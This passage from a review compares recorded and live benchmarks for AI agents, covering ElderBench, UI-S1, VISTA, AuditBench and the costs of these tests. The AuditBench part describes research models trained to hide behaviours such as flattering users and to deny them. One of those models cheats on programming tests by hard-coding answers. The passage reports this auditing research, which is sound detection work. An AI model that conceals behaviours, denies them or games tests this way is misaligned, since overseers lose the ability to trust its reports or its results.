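*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older people, goes further by merging several people's recordings of the same task into a graph. Each node is a screen and each arrow is an action that somebody took. The agent succeeds if it reaches the final node by any route in the graph. It can therefore choose its own route to some extent, but only from actions that at least one of the recorded people took.

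Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, instead changed the history the model sees. In their test, the model's own earlier outputs stay in its context, as they would in a live run, and the test ends at the first action that doesn't match the recording. They report that this score accounts for 93% of the variation in live AndroidWorld results, compared with 47% for an ordinary step-by-step score. The size of that improvement may depend on which models they included. Across the 11 models and training variants for which their results table gives both the new score and a live result, the new score's share works out at about 60%.

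Ending the test at the first mismatch also makes it stricter than a live run. The UI-S1-7B model completed 16.3% of the recorded tasks and 34.0% of the live ones. *UItron* (2025) likewise attributes a similar pattern in its results to the fact that any failed step fails a recorded task, while a live agent can recover.

### Agents whose job is to investigate

Choosing what to observe matters even more when an agent has to find out why something went wrong. In *VISTA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve a simulated robot. The robot's models stayed fixed, and the agent rewrote the "harness", the instructions and code that control how the robot uses those models. In one task, the robot had to put a carton on a rack and at first never succeeded. The agent added a check that the robot had lifted the carton, then found that the check measured the lift from the wrong starting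 position. After the agent corrected this, the robot succeeded every time.

The experiment compared two versions of the coding agent on four tasks to test the value of live probing. The passive version had to diagnose failures from recordings of the robot's attempts. The active version could also open a live scene, move the robot and test an explanation. The table shows the average gain in the robot's success rate, in percentage points, and the total tokens (units of text) the coding agent used per task.

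| Coding agent | Gain after one round | Gain after two rounds | Tokens after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 39.1 | 56.3 | 137.7 million |
| Live probing | 50.0 | 85.9 | 91.6 million |

Probing led to larger gains with a third fewer tokens, but the active version also had more evidence, because it made observations that weren't in any recording. The comparison therefore shows that being able to collect more evidence helped, but not that choosing the evidence did. A yoked control would separate these effects by giving the passive version a recording of everything the active version had tried. The passive version also wasn't limited to old recordings, because it could run its revised harness and see how the robot did. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, since there were only four tasks.

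In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents that investigate other language models. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

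They also tested the tools without the agent. In one standalone test, they ran a tool on fixed inputs and gave all the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt, again asking for ten guesses. This is a passive protocol with the same model as the reasoner. Tools that did well in the standalone tests often failed to help the agent, which they call a tool-to-agent gap.

Their results support this. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. A text-completion tool, which lets the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format, can reveal what the model learned in training. Giving the agent this tool hardly changed its success rate, which may be because the agents' records show no use of the tool in two-thirds of runs. When a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs for the tool, success rose to 58.0%. Each use also produced far more evidence, so better-chosen inputs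 may not explain the whole improvement.

Some tools made the agent's search worse. One gave it summaries of 50 conversations in which another program had already tested the model. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with no tool. Testing a tool on its own can't reveal this harm, because the test involves no search.

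In other runs, the agent had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

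### Why evaluators still use recordings

Sheshadri and colleagues built the standalone tests because running the agent for every design decision was too expensive. They ran it 16 times for each combination of 56 models and 13 set-ups, a total of 11,648 investigations. The standalone tests let them compare versions of a tool quickly and save the full investigations for the best ones.

Live web tests are expensive too. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists costs of $171 to $1,610 for running one agent through the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. The results also depend on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of the tasks for $1,577 with one set-up and 36.7% for $246 with another.

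A recording is also easier to repeat. *ElderBench* added a recorded test because live apps change their content, require logins and behave differently depending on the state of the account. On a recording, every model sees the same screens, so a difference between two models can't come from a website that changed between runs. A recording also provides more information per task, since a 20-step recording gives 20 scores and a live run gives a single pass or fail.

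Carefully prepared recorded tests can match live rankings fairly well. In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 situations from web use, robotics, games and other areas into multiple-choice questions. They report that model rankings on these questions correlate with those on SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which agents act in a simulation.

Selecting the questions took a lot of work, and only about 22% of the candidates were kept. Some were rejected because they had more than one correct answer. For example, one asked for the next action to delete an account with Lyft, the taxi service. The intended answer was to tap the Lyft icon, but opening the full list of apps and finding Lyft there would also have worked.
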